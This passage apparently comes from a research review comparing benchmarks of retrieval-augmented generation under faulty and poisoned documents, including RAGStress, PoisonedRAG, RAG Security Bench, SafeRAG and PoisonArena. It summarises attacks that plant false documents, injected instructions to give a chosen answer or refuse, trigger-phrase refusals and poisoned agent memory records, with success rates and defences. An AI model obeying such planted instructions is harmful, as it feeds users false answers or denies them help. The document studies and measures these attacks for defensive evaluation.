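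Set size is an imperfect measure of how confident the generator seems, because it also depends on the generator's accuracy during calibration. If a generator is often confidently wrong during calibration, it assigns low probabilities to right answers, which loosens the cut-off and makes all the sets bigger. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.76 between accuracy and set size across RAG methods, but the method itself links the two, so some of the correlation would appear however confident the generator was.

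Retrieval usually improved both scores. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, plain RAG raised accuracy on DialFact, a collection of claims from conversations, from 47% to 72%, and the average set shrank from 2.55 options to 2.05. On the maths questions, accuracy rose from 34% to 40%, but the average set grew slightly, from 3.48 options to 3.54. REPLUG, a method that reads each document separately and averages the resulting probabilities, was an extreme case. On one collection of general questions, it matched the better methods' accuracy of 67%, but its average set had 3.72 options, compared with 2.29 for plain RAG, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown.

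Nguyen and colleagues say in their abstract that the link between accuracy and certainty breaks under retrieval noise. Their main noise experiment supports this less strongly than the abstract suggests. On three datasets, they added ten random documents to the ten that the retriever had fetched. Scores barely changed on ODEX, a set of Python questions that the generator could mostly answer from memory. On DialFact and a set of questions about code changes, accuracy and certainty fell together for most methods.

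Their test of retrieval depth is a better example, since the extra documents are simply lower in the ranking. When a method called Fusion went from 10 to 50 documents on the code-change questions, accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, but the average set also shrank slightly, from 2.19 to 2.16. When HyDE, which searches with a made-up answer instead of the question, went from 10 to 500 documents, accuracy stayed at 73% and the average set shrank from 2.38 to 2.16. So certainty can stay the same or rise while accuracy fails to improve. But this dataset has only 82 test questions, and I would want to see the pattern on a larger one before relying on it.

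Irrelevant documents can lower accuracy when they replace useful ones. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues swapped the DialFact corpus for unrelated healthcare documents. Fusion's accuracy was 70% with the right corpus. With the wrong corpus, which was tested on a smaller set of questions, Fusion scored 34% and the generator alone scored 43%. Each question has three options, so 34% is about what guessing would give. The prompt in this test also included the generator's own confidence scores, which may have affected the result.

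### RAGStress

Yang and colleagues designed RAGStress, released in October 2026, to compare different kinds of document error under otherwise identical conditions. None of these other benchmarks makes that comparison.

They started from MMLU, a well-known collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. A language model, Claude 3 Haiku, turned each of 14,042 questions into a short reference article that gives the question, the options and the correct answer. It then produced twelve faulty versions of every article, using four types of error at three levels of severity:

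- Factual corruption replaces the correct answer with a plausible wrong one.
- Contradiction keeps the correct answer and adds a statement that a different one is correct.
- Numeric typo changes a number in the correct answer but keeps its letter.
- Off-topic filler adds two or three irrelevant sentences. Yang and colleagues call this "relevance poisoning", although no attacker is involved.

All the articles go into one index, and a filter determines which versions the retriever can return. For example, one condition allows only articles with subtle factual corruption. There are fifteen conditions: the twelve filtered ones, one with no documents, one with only clean articles and one with everything mixed together. Five models answered 700 questions under each condition, with five articles per question. The prompt was neutral and included no warning that the articles might be wrong.

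The table gives accuracy, averaged over the three severity levels where they apply.

| Documents | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Clean | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Off-topic filler | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Numeric typo | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
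| Contradiction | 51.0% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| Factual corruption | 52.2% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| All versions mixed | 82.4% | 95.0% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |

The five models score almost the same when the articles are clean, but differ by as much as 47 points when the articles are factually corrupted. An evaluator who tested only clean articles would conclude that an 8-billion-parameter model is as good as Opus 4.6 once it has the right documents.

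Closed-book accuracy is a poor guide to which models stay accurate when the documents contain errors. Without documents, Qwen3-32B did better than Opus 4.6, 83.1% to 78.6%, but under factual corruption it fell to about 30% while Opus 4.6 stayed at about 75%. With 700 questions per condition, sampling error is less than four points either way, so the gap under corruption isn't due to chance.

I'm less sure about the Opus 4.6 baseline, which is surprisingly low for a newer model from the same company as Sonnet 4. The scorer takes the first A, B, C or D in the reply as the answer. If it works as described, it would count a reply that opens with "Based on" as B, which would penalise models that explain themselves first. The main point doesn't depend on Opus 4.6, because Sonnet 4 beat DeepSeek R1 by almost ten points without documents, but the two were within two points of each other under factual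 corruption.

In the mixed condition, an average can hide a model's worst case. Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B score almost the same there, at 82.4% and 81.6%, but differ by 22 points under factual corruption. These data support Yang and colleagues' warning against using the mixed score to measure worst-case robustness.

### How much does the RAGStress design affect the results?

The biggest problem is that the articles come from the test questions. A clean article repeats the question and states the letter of the correct option, so the generator only has to copy that letter. This explains the near-perfect scores in the clean condition. It also makes those scores a poor estimate of how much good documents help a real system, where the answer may be in the middle of a long page written for another purpose.

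The same problem affects how the filler result should be read. Off-topic filler lowers accuracy by five points or less on average, but these articles still state the right letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.0% with them and only 42.3% with no documents, so it was evidently getting the answer from the articles. The result shows that a few irrelevant sentences next to an explicit answer do little harm. It doesn't contradict Nguyen and colleagues' finding that a corpus of irrelevant documents can ruin accuracy, because there the answer was missing. Even within RAGStress, some filler does more harm than the average, and the filler labelled "obvious" lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 9.5 points.

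Numeric typos have a similar weakness. They leave the letter intact, and they can matter only if the correct answer contains a number. Many answers in subjects such as philosophy don't. A wrong dose in a medical document could be far more harmful than these scores suggest.

A second concern is that Claude 3 Haiku wrote all the corruptions. Another model or a human editor would make different mistakes, and two of the five tested models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, belong to the same family as Haiku, which could give them an advantage. A large advantage should have helped both, but Sonnet 4 did no better than DeepSeek R1 under factual corruption, which is reassuring but not conclusive. Yang and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a different model writing the errors, which would settle whether the family connection affected the results.

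The severity labels are also hard to interpret. Haiku was told to make an error subtle, moderate or obvious, and nobody checked whether people would see the results that way. The labels also mean different things for different types of error. For factual corruption they refer to how plausible the wrong answer is, and for contradictions to how assertively the article states it. Severity made almost no difference under factual corruption. Under contradiction, the "moderate" versions did the most damage to four of the five models, with Sonnet 4 at 41.1% compared with about 56% for the other two levels. Yang and colleagues conclude that moderate contradictions can be more damaging than obvious ones. This may be right, but Haiku's "moderate" texts may simply have happened to be the most convincing.

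Finally, in the filtered conditions no clean document competes with the faulty ones. Under factual corruption, the only article about the question gives the wrong answer, and the generator can check it only against its own memory. This could happen in a private corpus with a single page on a topic. In a larger corpus, a correct page will often be retrieved alongside the wrong one, and the filtered scores don't measure how the generator handles that case.

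The mixed condition does not fill this gap. About 79% of the articles retrieved there are corrupted versions, but "corrupted" includes typos and filler. Of the thirteen versions of each article, seven give only the correct letter (one clean, three with typos and three with filler), three give both a correct and a wrong letter, and three give only a wrong one. The mixed corpus is therefore much easier than the 79% suggests. A more informative test would vary the number of factually wrong articles among the five, from none to all, and Yang and colleagues list something like this as future work.

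Even with these limitations, the results show that a false answer in the document did far more damage than clutter around a true one, for every model tested. The exact percentages apply only to this set of articles, and Yang and colleagues say that these percentages don't predict failure rates for deployed systems.

### What should a model do when a document contradicts it?

RAGStress counts it as a failure when a model repeats a false answer from an article, whereas KnowShiftQA counts this as a success. A model that always followed its documents would therefore score well on KnowShiftQA and poorly on RAGStress.

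Other tests also differ on whether the right answer is the one in the document or the true one. FaithEval, a benchmark of faithfulness to supplied text, has a counterfactual task in which the right answer is the one in the document, even though it is false. RAGuard rewards a model for reaching the true verdict despite the posts. The definition in *RARE* also treats the true answer as the right one, at least when the model can answer correctly from memory.

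The case for following the documents is strongest when someone has chosen them as the authority. A school that uses a particular textbook, or a company with its own refund policy, wants answers from that text. The documents may also be newer than the model's training data, in which case the model's disagreement with them is the problem that RAG should fix. Zheng and colleagues argue that a model that overrides the textbook is failing to follow instructions, however honest its answer might seem. They point out that GPT-4 did slightly worse than the much weaker GPT-3.5 on simple questions about altered passages, and suggest that GPT-4 was too confident in what it had learned.

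The objection is that most corpora aren't reliable enough for a model to simply repeat what is in them. If the documents come from the open web, such a model will pass on every error and planted falsehood they contain. A user who asks where halophiles live presumably wants the correct answer, even if the documents give a wrong one.

I think both sides are right about their own cases but disagree about what the documents are for, which the model often isn't told. RAGStress uses a neutral prompt that doesn't say whether the articles are authoritative or merely possible evidence, so it isn't obvious that a model that follows them has made a mistake. RAGuard's prompt warns that the documents may be wrong, which makes it fairer to penalise a model for relying on them.

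However, following a correct document and resisting a wrong one aren't perfect opposites, and *ClashEval* measures them separately, using questions on which only the document is right and questions on which only the model's own answer is right. The figures below show how often each model followed the document.

| Model | Only the document is right | Only the model's own answer is right |
|---|---|---|
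| Claude Opus (2024) | 90.1% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet (2024) | 88.1% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o made equally good use of correct documents, but GPT-4o followed wrong ones about twice as often. A test made only of wrong documents would rank Claude Opus higher if it rewarded resisting them and GPT-4o higher if it rewarded following them. Either way, it wouldn't show that Claude Opus was better at telling correct documents from wrong ones. These models are old, but the argument for testing with both kinds of document doesn't depend on them.

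A system could also report the disagreement, for example by answering that the textbook says halophiles love pressure but other sources say salt. For many users this would be the most helpful reply, but multiple-choice tests don't allow it. Zeng and colleagues mention AVeriTeC, an earlier fact-checking dataset in which models are supposed to avoid a firm verdict when the evidence conflicts. RAGuard would count such a response as wrong.

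An evaluator choosing between these benchmarks should first decide how far the system under test should rely on its documents, and then state that rule in the prompt. Without it, a low score may mean only that the model relied on the documents more or less than the benchmark's designers expected.

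## Which benchmarks test deliberate poisoning?

Much of the testing of RAG systems against attackers follows a protocol from *PoisonedRAG* (Wei Zou, Runpeng Geng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced both an attack and a way to measure it. Later researchers kept most of the measurement method but changed the attacks, generators and defences.

### The PoisonedRAG protocol

Zou and colleagues used three question sets, each with its own corpus: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts from Wikipedia), HotpotQA (5.2 million texts, with questions that require combining facts) and MS MARCO (8.8 million texts from the web). In each of ten rounds, they attacked ten new questions drawn at random from each set, for a total of 100 per set. All the questions had short factual answers, which made scoring easier. They used GPT-4 to generate a target answer for each question and checked by hand that it differed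 from the correct one.

The attack added five planted documents per question, and the retriever passed the top five documents to the generator. With PaLM 2, the default generator, the unattacked system correctly answered 70% of the sampled questions from Natural Questions, 80% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS MARCO. An attacker with no access to the retriever achieved an attack success rate (ASR) of 97%, 99% and 91% respectively.

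Those numbers depend heavily on planting five documents per question and retrieving five. Precision, recall and F1 are the same when these two counts are equal, so the F1 of 0.96 on Natural Questions means that on average 4.8 of the five documents in the prompt came from the attacker. This happened even though all 500 planted documents together would make up less than 0.02% of the corpus. The experiment therefore shows that generators of that period repeated a claim when almost every document in the prompt made it. It doesn't show what happens when one planted document appears among four clean ones.

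Zou and colleagues also ran weaker attacks for comparison, which help to distinguish getting a document retrieved from getting the model to give the false answer. On Natural Questions, documents written only to rank highly filled the whole prompt but produced the target answer just 3% of the time. Documents that stated the false answer but weren't tailored to the retriever had an F1 of 0.48 and an ASR of 69%. On HotpotQA, the same untailored documents had an F1 of 0.99 and an ASR of 100%. Plain misinformation did as well there as the full attack, so HotpotQA is poorly suited to comparing sophisticated attacks with simple ones.

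The researchers measured the attack success rate by substring matching and also checked the answers by hand. The automatic count was higher than the manual count in eight of ten comparisons, by up to eight points. This difference doesn't change the conclusion about these models, but it could reorder two attacks with similar scores.

### RAG Security Bench

By 2025 there were many attacks, but their inventors had tested them on different questions. Zhang and colleagues built RAG Security Bench, released in May 2025, to compare them under the same conditions. It covers 13 attacks and seven defences. It uses the three question sets above, plus SQuAD, whose questions crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles, and BoolQ, which has yes/no questions.

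Seven of the attacks are meant to produce a chosen wrong answer, three a refusal, and three a refusal when the question contains a trigger phrase. Each group has its own 100 questions per set, excluding any that already get the attacker's answer, and GPT-4o-mini both generates and judges the answers. In ten attacks the attacker knows the exact question, while in the trigger attacks the attacker knows only a phrase. Six attacks use the retriever's parameters, and none use the generator's.

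These are some of the results on the original Natural Questions corpus. The F1 column measures how well the planted documents were retrieved.

| Attack | What the attacker adds | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | False statements | 82% | 27% | 62% | 0.96 |
| Instruction injection, black-box | An instruction to give the target answer | 82% | 2% | 94% | 0.91 |
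| CorruptRAG-AK | False statements | 82% | 4% | 88% | 0.95 |
| JamInject | An instruction to refuse | 99% | 15% | 85% | 0.75 |
| AgentPoison | An instruction to refuse, tied to a trigger | 97% | 1% | 99% | 1.00 |
| Phantom | An instruction to refuse, tied to a trigger | 97% | 99% | 0% | 0.00 |

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the simple instruction injection beats the more elaborate PoisonedRAG by 32 points. Zou and colleagues found the reverse, with 97% for PoisonedRAG and 62% for instruction injection. The two versions of instruction injection differ, and Zhang and colleagues' version reached the prompt more often (an F1 of 0.91 against 0.73). The generators also differ, and newer models may be better at following instructions, including malicious ones.

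PoisonedRAG's own fall from 97% to 62% is at least partly due to the language model that wrote the planted documents. Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini for this step. When they had GPT-4.1 write the documents instead and kept the same generator, the ASR rose to 84%. They chose the weaker writer because of cost, estimating about $10 for one question set compared with $390 for GPT-4. The 62% therefore applies to an attacker using a cheap model, and one with a larger budget would probably do better against the same system.

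CorruptRAG's 88% score doesn't show what the attack achieves with the single planted document it was designed around. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which introduced CorruptRAG, limits the attacker to one planted text per question. With one planted document and five retrieved, F1 can't exceed 0.33, but the benchmark reports 0.95 on Natural Questions and 1.00 on HotpotQA. An F1 of 1.00 is possible only if the attacker planted exactly five documents and the retriever returned all of them. Five of that paper's seven authors also worked on the benchmark, so the larger allowance was probably a deliberate choice to treat all attacks alike, but it removes the constraint that made the attack interesting.

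Before the attack, accuracy is 82% on the questions for attacks that aim for a chosen wrong answer and 99% on those for refusal attacks. These baselines differ because the target answer of a refusal attack is "I don't know", so the selection rule excludes every question that the system already declined to answer. Hardly any failures remain after that, so most of the system's failures on Natural Questions were apparently refusals. The accuracy drops from refusal attacks therefore aren't comparable with those from the other attacks, because refusal attacks are tested on easier questions.

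Phantom scored zero because the retriever never fetched the attack's documents under cosine similarity. When Zhang and colleagues ranked documents by dot product instead, Phantom's ASR was 97%. They also found that most attacks became much weaker when they added more correct documents to the corpus.

### Reading ASR beside accuracy

The defences work at different points in the pipeline. Paraphrasing rewords the question before the search. InstructRAG has the generator explain how the documents support its answer and use what it learned in training if they don't help. RobustRAG generates an answer from each document separately and combines the results by keyword. AstuteRAG has the generator write down what it learned in training and merge that with the documents.

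The other three try to detect planted documents. A perplexity filter removes text that is unusually hard for a language model to predict, and a norm filter removes documents whose vectors are unusually long. TrustRAG groups the retrieved documents by similarity, discards groups that look planted, and has the generator answer from the remaining documents and its own knowledge.

Each cell below gives the ASR followed by accuracy, again on Natural Questions.

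| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Instruction injection | JamInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% / 27% | 94% / 2% | 85% / 15% |
| Paraphrasing | 62% / 25% | 93% / 1% | 88% / 11% |
| InstructRAG | 57% / 39% | 41% / 54% | 7% / 79% |
| RobustRAG | 31% / 43% | 28% / 39% | 53% / 42% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% / 39% | 42% / 42% | 8% / 78% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% / 27% | 94% / 3% | 85% / 15% |
| Norm filter | 61% / 27% | 94% / 3% | 85% / 15% |
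| TrustRAG | 5% / 68% | 3% / 72% | 1% / 75% |

RobustRAG has a lower attack success rate (ASR) than InstructRAG against instruction injection (28% versus 41%), but also lower accuracy (39% versus 54%). An evaluator who looked only at ASR would choose RobustRAG, although its users would get fewer correct answers. A third of RobustRAG's answers were neither correct nor the attacker's target answer.

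TrustRAG appears to be the most effective defence against PoisonedRAG, cutting the attack success rate from 62% to 5% and raising accuracy from 27% to 68%, though accuracy remains well below the 82% that the undefended system scored with no attack. The Phantom results suggest that this loss comes at least partly from TrustRAG itself. None of Phantom's poisoned documents were retrieved, so the undefended system was effectively running on clean ones. Even so, adding TrustRAG lowered accuracy from 99% to 82% on Natural Questions, from 97% to 59% on HotpotQA and from 97% to 69% on MS MARCO.

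Zhang and colleagues found in TrustRAG's logs that its first stage often removed all five documents, even when none was poisoned. Across the seven attacks designed to produce a chosen answer, TrustRAG's accuracy stayed between 68% and 72% on Natural Questions and between 56% and 61% on HotpotQA, almost regardless of the attack. This is what we would expect if the system mostly ignored the documents and answered from what the generator learned in training. That approach would work tolerably for questions about Wikipedia but badly for questions about a company's private records, which were not in the generator's training data.

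The protocol also favours a defence of this kind, because discarding every retrieved document is close to the right decision when nearly all of them are planted. Doing so is much less attractive when one document out of five is false. The same setting is unfair to RobustRAG, which Xu and colleagues describe as a defence for a bounded amount of corruption. Combining answers from separate documents can't recover the truth if almost all of the documents are false.

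The perplexity filter had little effect because most of the planted documents looked like ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues add that a large corpus mixes so many styles that no threshold separates genuine documents from planted ones. On MS MARCO, however, the filter cut AgentPoison's ASR from 100% to 40%. The norm filter was unlikely to work because it assumes that attackers lengthen their documents' vectors to gain similarity, which helps under dot product but not under cosine similarity.

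Trigger phrases also distort some of these results, because they can make even an unattacked system refuse to answer. Paraphrasing raised Phantom's ASR on Natural Questions from 0% to 30%, most likely because the reworded questions caused such refusals. A similar pattern appears in a conversational version of the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the three trigger attacks had ASRs of 69% to 73% even though the retriever fetched almost none of their documents.

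### SafeRAG

The attacks in RAG Security Bench mostly produce a short wrong answer or a refusal. SafeRAG covers subtler damage to longer answers. To build it, Liang and colleagues collected Chinese news reports from August and September 2024 on politics, finance, technology, culture and the military. They used the language model DeepSeek to turn the reports into 110 "what", "why" and "how" questions with supporting passages, and kept 100 after a manual check. Because the news was recent, the generators probably couldn't answer from memory.

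There are four attack tasks:

- "Silver noise" adds passages that are relevant but repeat only part of the answer, so they crowd out the rest.
- "Inter-context conflict" adds an edited version of a gold passage that contradicts the original.
- "Soft ad" adds a passage with a product promotion worked into the news.
- "White denial-of-service" adds a passage that poses as a safety warning and discredits the honest evidence, so that the system refuses.

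An ordinary accuracy test would largely miss the first and third of these, because a correct answer can still be incomplete or contain an advertisement.

The tester can insert the attack text into the corpus, the list of retrieved passages or the list that remains after filtering. At the two later stages, the attack text replaces genuine passages at the bottom of the list. By default, three of the six passages are attack texts in the silver noise task, and one of the two in the other tasks. The generator therefore receives equal numbers of attack texts and genuine passages, which is a harder test of judgement than a prompt full of planted documents.

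Retrieval is a weaker part of the design. In Liang and colleagues' conflict task, the collection for each question contains two gold passages and one attack passage, and the retriever returns two of the three. A retriever that picked at random would therefore return the attack passage two times out of three. Getting an attack passage retrieved from among millions of texts, as in PoisonedRAG's protocol, is much harder.

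The benchmark tests 14 components: four retrievers, two filters and eight generators. A hybrid retriever with re-ranking resisted silver noise best but was more susceptible than the others to conflicting passages. A lightly edited gold passage is nearly as relevant as the original, so a ranker that is good at judging relevance will rank it highly. One filter, which compresses the retrieved text, removed advertisements and false warnings, but also details that the generator needed to give a full answer or resolve a conflict. The other filter, which checks whether passages support an answer, did almost nothing against advertisements or refusals.

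The generators differed more. Liang and colleagues report how often attacks failed, and the table converts this to ASR for six of the eight.

| Generator | Conflict | Soft ad | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34% | 71% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 63% | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 31% | 62% | 83% |
| Qwen 7B | 25% | 53% | 43% |
| Baichuan 13B | 13% | 41% | 0% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 45% | 73% | 0% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that lighter models are safer than stronger ones. The table supports this for refusals and for Baichuan 13B, but ChatGLM 6B, the smallest model tested, did worst of all eight on conflicts and advertisements. A score of 0% on refusals may show only that the two models didn't act on the false warning's instruction, which could reflect good judgement or a weakness at following any instruction in a long prompt. Testing the same models with legitimate instructions would help distinguish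 these explanations.

All of these generators are now obsolete, so the table records how models behaved in 2024. The refusal column also shows why keyword scoring needs a second measure. GPT-4 and DeepSeek had almost the same ASR, but their multiple-choice scores for the same task were 0.48 and 0.21. GPT-4's answers evidently kept more of the facts, perhaps because it sometimes mentioned the warning and then answered anyway.

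### Competing attackers

Every test so far assumes one attacker per question. In practice, two companies might both want to be named as the best supplier, or two political groups might plant opposite claims. *PoisonArena* (Chen et al., 2025) is a benchmark for this case, in which attackers want incompatible answers to the same question.

The bridge opened in 1932, but attacker A wants the system to say 1923 and attacker B wants it to say 1928. Each might succeed 90% of the time alone, but they can't both succeed that often when they attack together, because the system normally gives one year. Their documents compete for the same few places in the prompt, and the generator then chooses between the claims that get through. An attack can therefore lose because the rival's documents rank higher or because they are more convincing.

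Chen and colleagues rank attacks with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning the results of pairwise contests into strengths. If attacks A and B have strengths a and b, the model gives

probability that A beats B = a / (a + b).

If A has a strength of 3 and its rival has a strength of 1, A should win three out of four contests. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, Chen and colleagues found that many attacks that succeeded alone failed against rivals. A high attack success rate (ASR) in a single-attacker benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how an attack will do when several attackers poison the same corpus.

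Giving each attack a single strength is a simplification, however, because this model cannot represent cycles. For example, attack A might beat B by ranking higher, B might beat C by being more persuasive, and C might beat A for some other reason.

A ranking of attackers also doesn't measure harm to the user. Suppose that each attacker's ASR has halved, with A getting its answer on 45% of questions and B on 40%, and that the system is right on the other 15%. Planted falsehoods still make up 85% of the answers. Benchmarks with several attackers should therefore report the combined share of false answers as well as each attacker's share.

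### Health questions

Most of these benchmarks use trivia questions, where a wrong answer does little harm. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence in the Health Domain*, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) used common health questions with accepted answers based on medical evidence. They controlled the mix of helpful, harmful and adversarial documents, the last of which were written to promote misinformation. They also varied whether the question's wording agreed with the accepted answer, contradicted it or was neutral.

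Adversarial documents substantially reduced agreement with the accepted answers, but agreement fell much less when helpful documents were also present. The standard protocol can't show the effect of mixing the two because planted documents fill nearly the whole prompt. Varying the wording of the questions is also useful, because someone who asks why a remedy works has already assumed that it does, and a benchmark with only neutral questions would miss any effect of that assumption.

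The design doesn't measure how often an attacker could get such documents retrieved from a real medical corpus. That rate would presumably be very different for a hospital's own guidelines than for an open web search.

### Images and agents

RAG Security Bench also tests multimodal RAG, in which the system retrieves pictures with their descriptions. Zhang and colleagues used InfoSeek, a set of questions about images, with a corpus of 481,782 image–text pairs. The attacker adds pairs for 50 target questions. An attack designed for this setting had ASRs between 68% and 96% across six generators, and a version of PoisonedRAG adapted to image–text pairs had ASRs between 66% and 85%.

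With only 50 questions, the margins of error are wide. The purpose-built attack's ASR of 93% against GPT-4o-mini has a 95% interval of about 82% to 97%. A low ASR alone also doesn't show that a model resisted an attack. Instruction injection had an ASR of 45% against GPT-4.1, compared with 88% to 99% against the other five models, but GPT-4.1's accuracy was only 1%, so more than half of its answers were neither the target nor correct.

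Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on an agent that looks up earlier questions and solutions in a memory of 10,000 records and reasons step by step towards an answer. They targeted 100 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several steps of common-sense reasoning. CorruptRAG-AK's attack success rate ranged from 51% for GPT-4o to 94% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

These percentages probably overstate the effect of the attack, because any ordinary mistake on a yes/no question matches the target. With instruction injection against DeepSeek-V3, for example, accuracy was 25% and the ASR was 75%. Zhang and colleagues say they chose these questions at random and don't mention the filter they used for text, so the ASR may include errors the agent would have made anyway.

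Refusal attacks avoid this problem because "I do not know" is neither yes nor no. AgentPoison had an ASR of 83% against GPT-4o and 4% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Claude's accuracy was only 37%, so a low ASR again doesn't prove that the agent was working properly.

The attacker in the agent test is also unusually powerful. In the adapted attacks, the planted record includes the search key under which the agent will find it, and that key matches the target question exactly. Someone who can only write a web page or send a message doesn't have this access. The test also scores only the final answer, not whether the agent sent an email, deleted a file or took any other harmful action, though such actions are the main reason to worry about agents in particular. Zhang and colleagues leave agents with more complex tools to future work.

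### Which attackers the benchmarks cover

The table includes Lee and Kim's benchmark of differently worded planted documents, since it also makes a specific assumption about the attacker.

| Benchmark | What the attacker can add | What the attacker knows | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG's protocol | Five documents per question | The question; in one version, the retriever's parameters | Target answers, retrieval of planted documents |
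| RAG Security Bench, text | Documents for a question or a trigger phrase | The question or the trigger; for six attacks, the retriever's parameters | Target answers or refusals, accuracy, retrieval |
| RAG Security Bench, images | Image–text pairs | The question and its image | Target answers or refusals, accuracy |
| RAG Security Bench, agents | Memory records, including their search keys | The question or a trigger | Target answers or refusals, accuracy |
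| SafeRAG | Passages at any of three stages | The question and the gold passages | Facts covered, attack keywords, retrieval |
| PoisonArena | Documents from several rival attackers | The question | Which attacker prevails |
| Amirshahi and colleagues | Misleading health documents | The question | Agreement with the accepted answer |
| Lee and Kim | Six documents making one claim in different words | The question | Correct, target, refusal or other wrong answer |

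In nearly every row, the attacker knows the question in advance. The trigger attacks are a partial exception, but they only cause refusals. None of these benchmarks includes an attacker who wants to slant the system's answers on a whole topic, however users phrase their questions. Zhang and colleagues left out two attacks of this kind because their results depend too much on the topic.

The attackers in the table also do not modify the models. Tran and colleagues describe backdoor attacks in which someone tampers with the retriever or the generator during training, so that a trigger later activates hidden behaviour. Filtering the corpus would not find the cause, since the corpus may be clean. The benchmarks do not cover attackers who edit legitimate documents either, although Xu and colleagues list such an attack.

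Not all attacks aim to produce a wrong answer. Of the 64 attack papers in Xu and colleagues' survey, 16 are mainly about extracting private information from the corpus or finding out whether a particular document is in it. A system could leak a confidential record while answering correctly, and none of the scores above would detect the leak. Tran and colleagues also describe attacks that make answers systematically worse or more prejudiced for one group of people. Detecting those requires comparing answers across groups, because any single answer may look acceptable.

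RAG Security Bench also doesn't test attackers who adapt to the defence they face. TrustRAG's 5% ASR is for documents written to attack a system without TrustRAG. An attacker who knew how the filter grouped documents might succeed considerably more often, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much more.

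## Do benchmark scores carry over to other systems and attackers?

An attack success rate (ASR) measures how one attack performs against one combination of corpus, retriever and generator. In RAG Security Bench, for example, the black-box version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of the Natural Questions sample. When researchers change the attack or any part of the system one at a time, the rate often changes a lot.

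### More correct documents in the corpus

Zhang and colleagues made two larger copies of each corpus, adding 5 correct texts per attacked question to one and 30 to the other. They kept the questions and attacks the same. For Natural Questions, this added 500 or 3,000 texts to a corpus of 2.7 million.

The table gives ASRs and, in brackets, the average number of planted documents among the five in the prompt. This average is five times the F1 score, assuming the attacker plants five documents per question.

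| Attack | Original corpus | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% (4.8) | 11% (2.4) | 3% (1.0) |
| Instruction injection, black-box | 94% (4.6) | 16% (1.0) | 8% (0.4) |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% (4.8) | 50% (2.0) | 20% (0.9) |
| JamInject | 85% (3.8) | 3% (0.3) | 2% (0.1) |

In the original corpus, the unattacked system usually found only one correct text among its top five, so the planted documents had little competition. The added texts push planted documents out of the prompt and contradict the ones that remain. Both effects seem to matter, because with five texts added, PoisonedRAG still supplied about half of the prompt but its ASR fell to less than a fifth of its original value.

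The ranking of the attacks changes too. Instruction injection did best in the original corpus, but with five added texts per question, CorruptRAG-AK did three times as well as instruction injection. CorruptRAG-AK also beat PoisonedRAG with fewer planted documents in the prompt, so each of its documents must have been more persuasive. Much of this difference didn't show in the original corpus because almost everything in the prompt was planted.

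The falling ASRs overstate how well the added texts protected the system. Without an attack, the system answered 98% of these questions correctly in both enlarged corpora. PoisonedRAG lowered that to 65% with five added texts and to 89% with thirty. With five, accuracy fell by 33 points although the ASR was only 11%, because about a quarter of the answers were neither correct nor the attacker's target.

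GPT-4o-mini wrote the added texts to support the correct answer, and each one opens with the attacked question, which raises its similarity score. Ordinary pages rarely open this way, so the experiment is closer to testing a defence in which the corpus owner writes extra FAQ entries for exactly the questions under attack than to testing a corpus that happens to cover a topic well.

The number of correct documents in a real corpus depends on the question. A public corpus may have hundreds of pages that name the capital of France, while a company may have one page on its refund policy. In RAGuard's collection of Reddit posts, only 36% of the political claims had a supporting post. Like Zhang and colleagues, an evaluator can measure this by running the questions without an attack and counting how many of the top k documents support the right answer. Attackers choose their questions, so the ASR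 on questions with few correct documents is more relevant to security than the ASR on all questions.

### Retrieval settings

Retrieving more documents gives planted ones more chances to reach the prompt, but it also brings in clean ones that may contradict them. On the original Natural Questions corpus, Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks worked well regardless of k, the number of documents retrieved, because the extra clean documents were mostly irrelevant. In the enlarged corpora, a larger k brought in more planted documents but generally didn't raise the attack success rate (ASR). The exceptions were the two versions of CorruptRAG, which did better as k grew when five correct texts were added per question.

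Pereira and colleagues tested 432 configurations, combining two question sets, three retrievers, three values of k, three arrangements of poisoned and clean databases, four ways of cutting documents into chunks, and two generators. They used regression to estimate the average effect of each setting. Raising k from 2 to 5 made a planted document 9 percentage points more likely to reach the prompt. It changed the ASR by at most 4.4 points, since this effect wasn't among the five largest they listed.

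The choice of retriever mattered more. Compared with BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the question, a retriever that compares vectors lowered the ASR by 7 points on average, and one that follows links between related documents lowered it by 14. Both retrievers helped much more on MS MARCO than on HotpotQA, where planted documents reached the prompt almost every time at higher values of k. The study also covers only one attack and 100 pairs of questions, so there is little reason to expect the same 14-point drop on a third corpus.

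Adding a second, clean copy of the database lowered the ASR by 4.4 points. Poisoning that copy too then raised it by 6.2 points, so the ASR was only about 2 points higher with two poisoned copies than with one. The drop from adding the clean copy is consistent with the results from the enlarged corpora, since in both cases more correct text competes with the poisoned text for retrieval.

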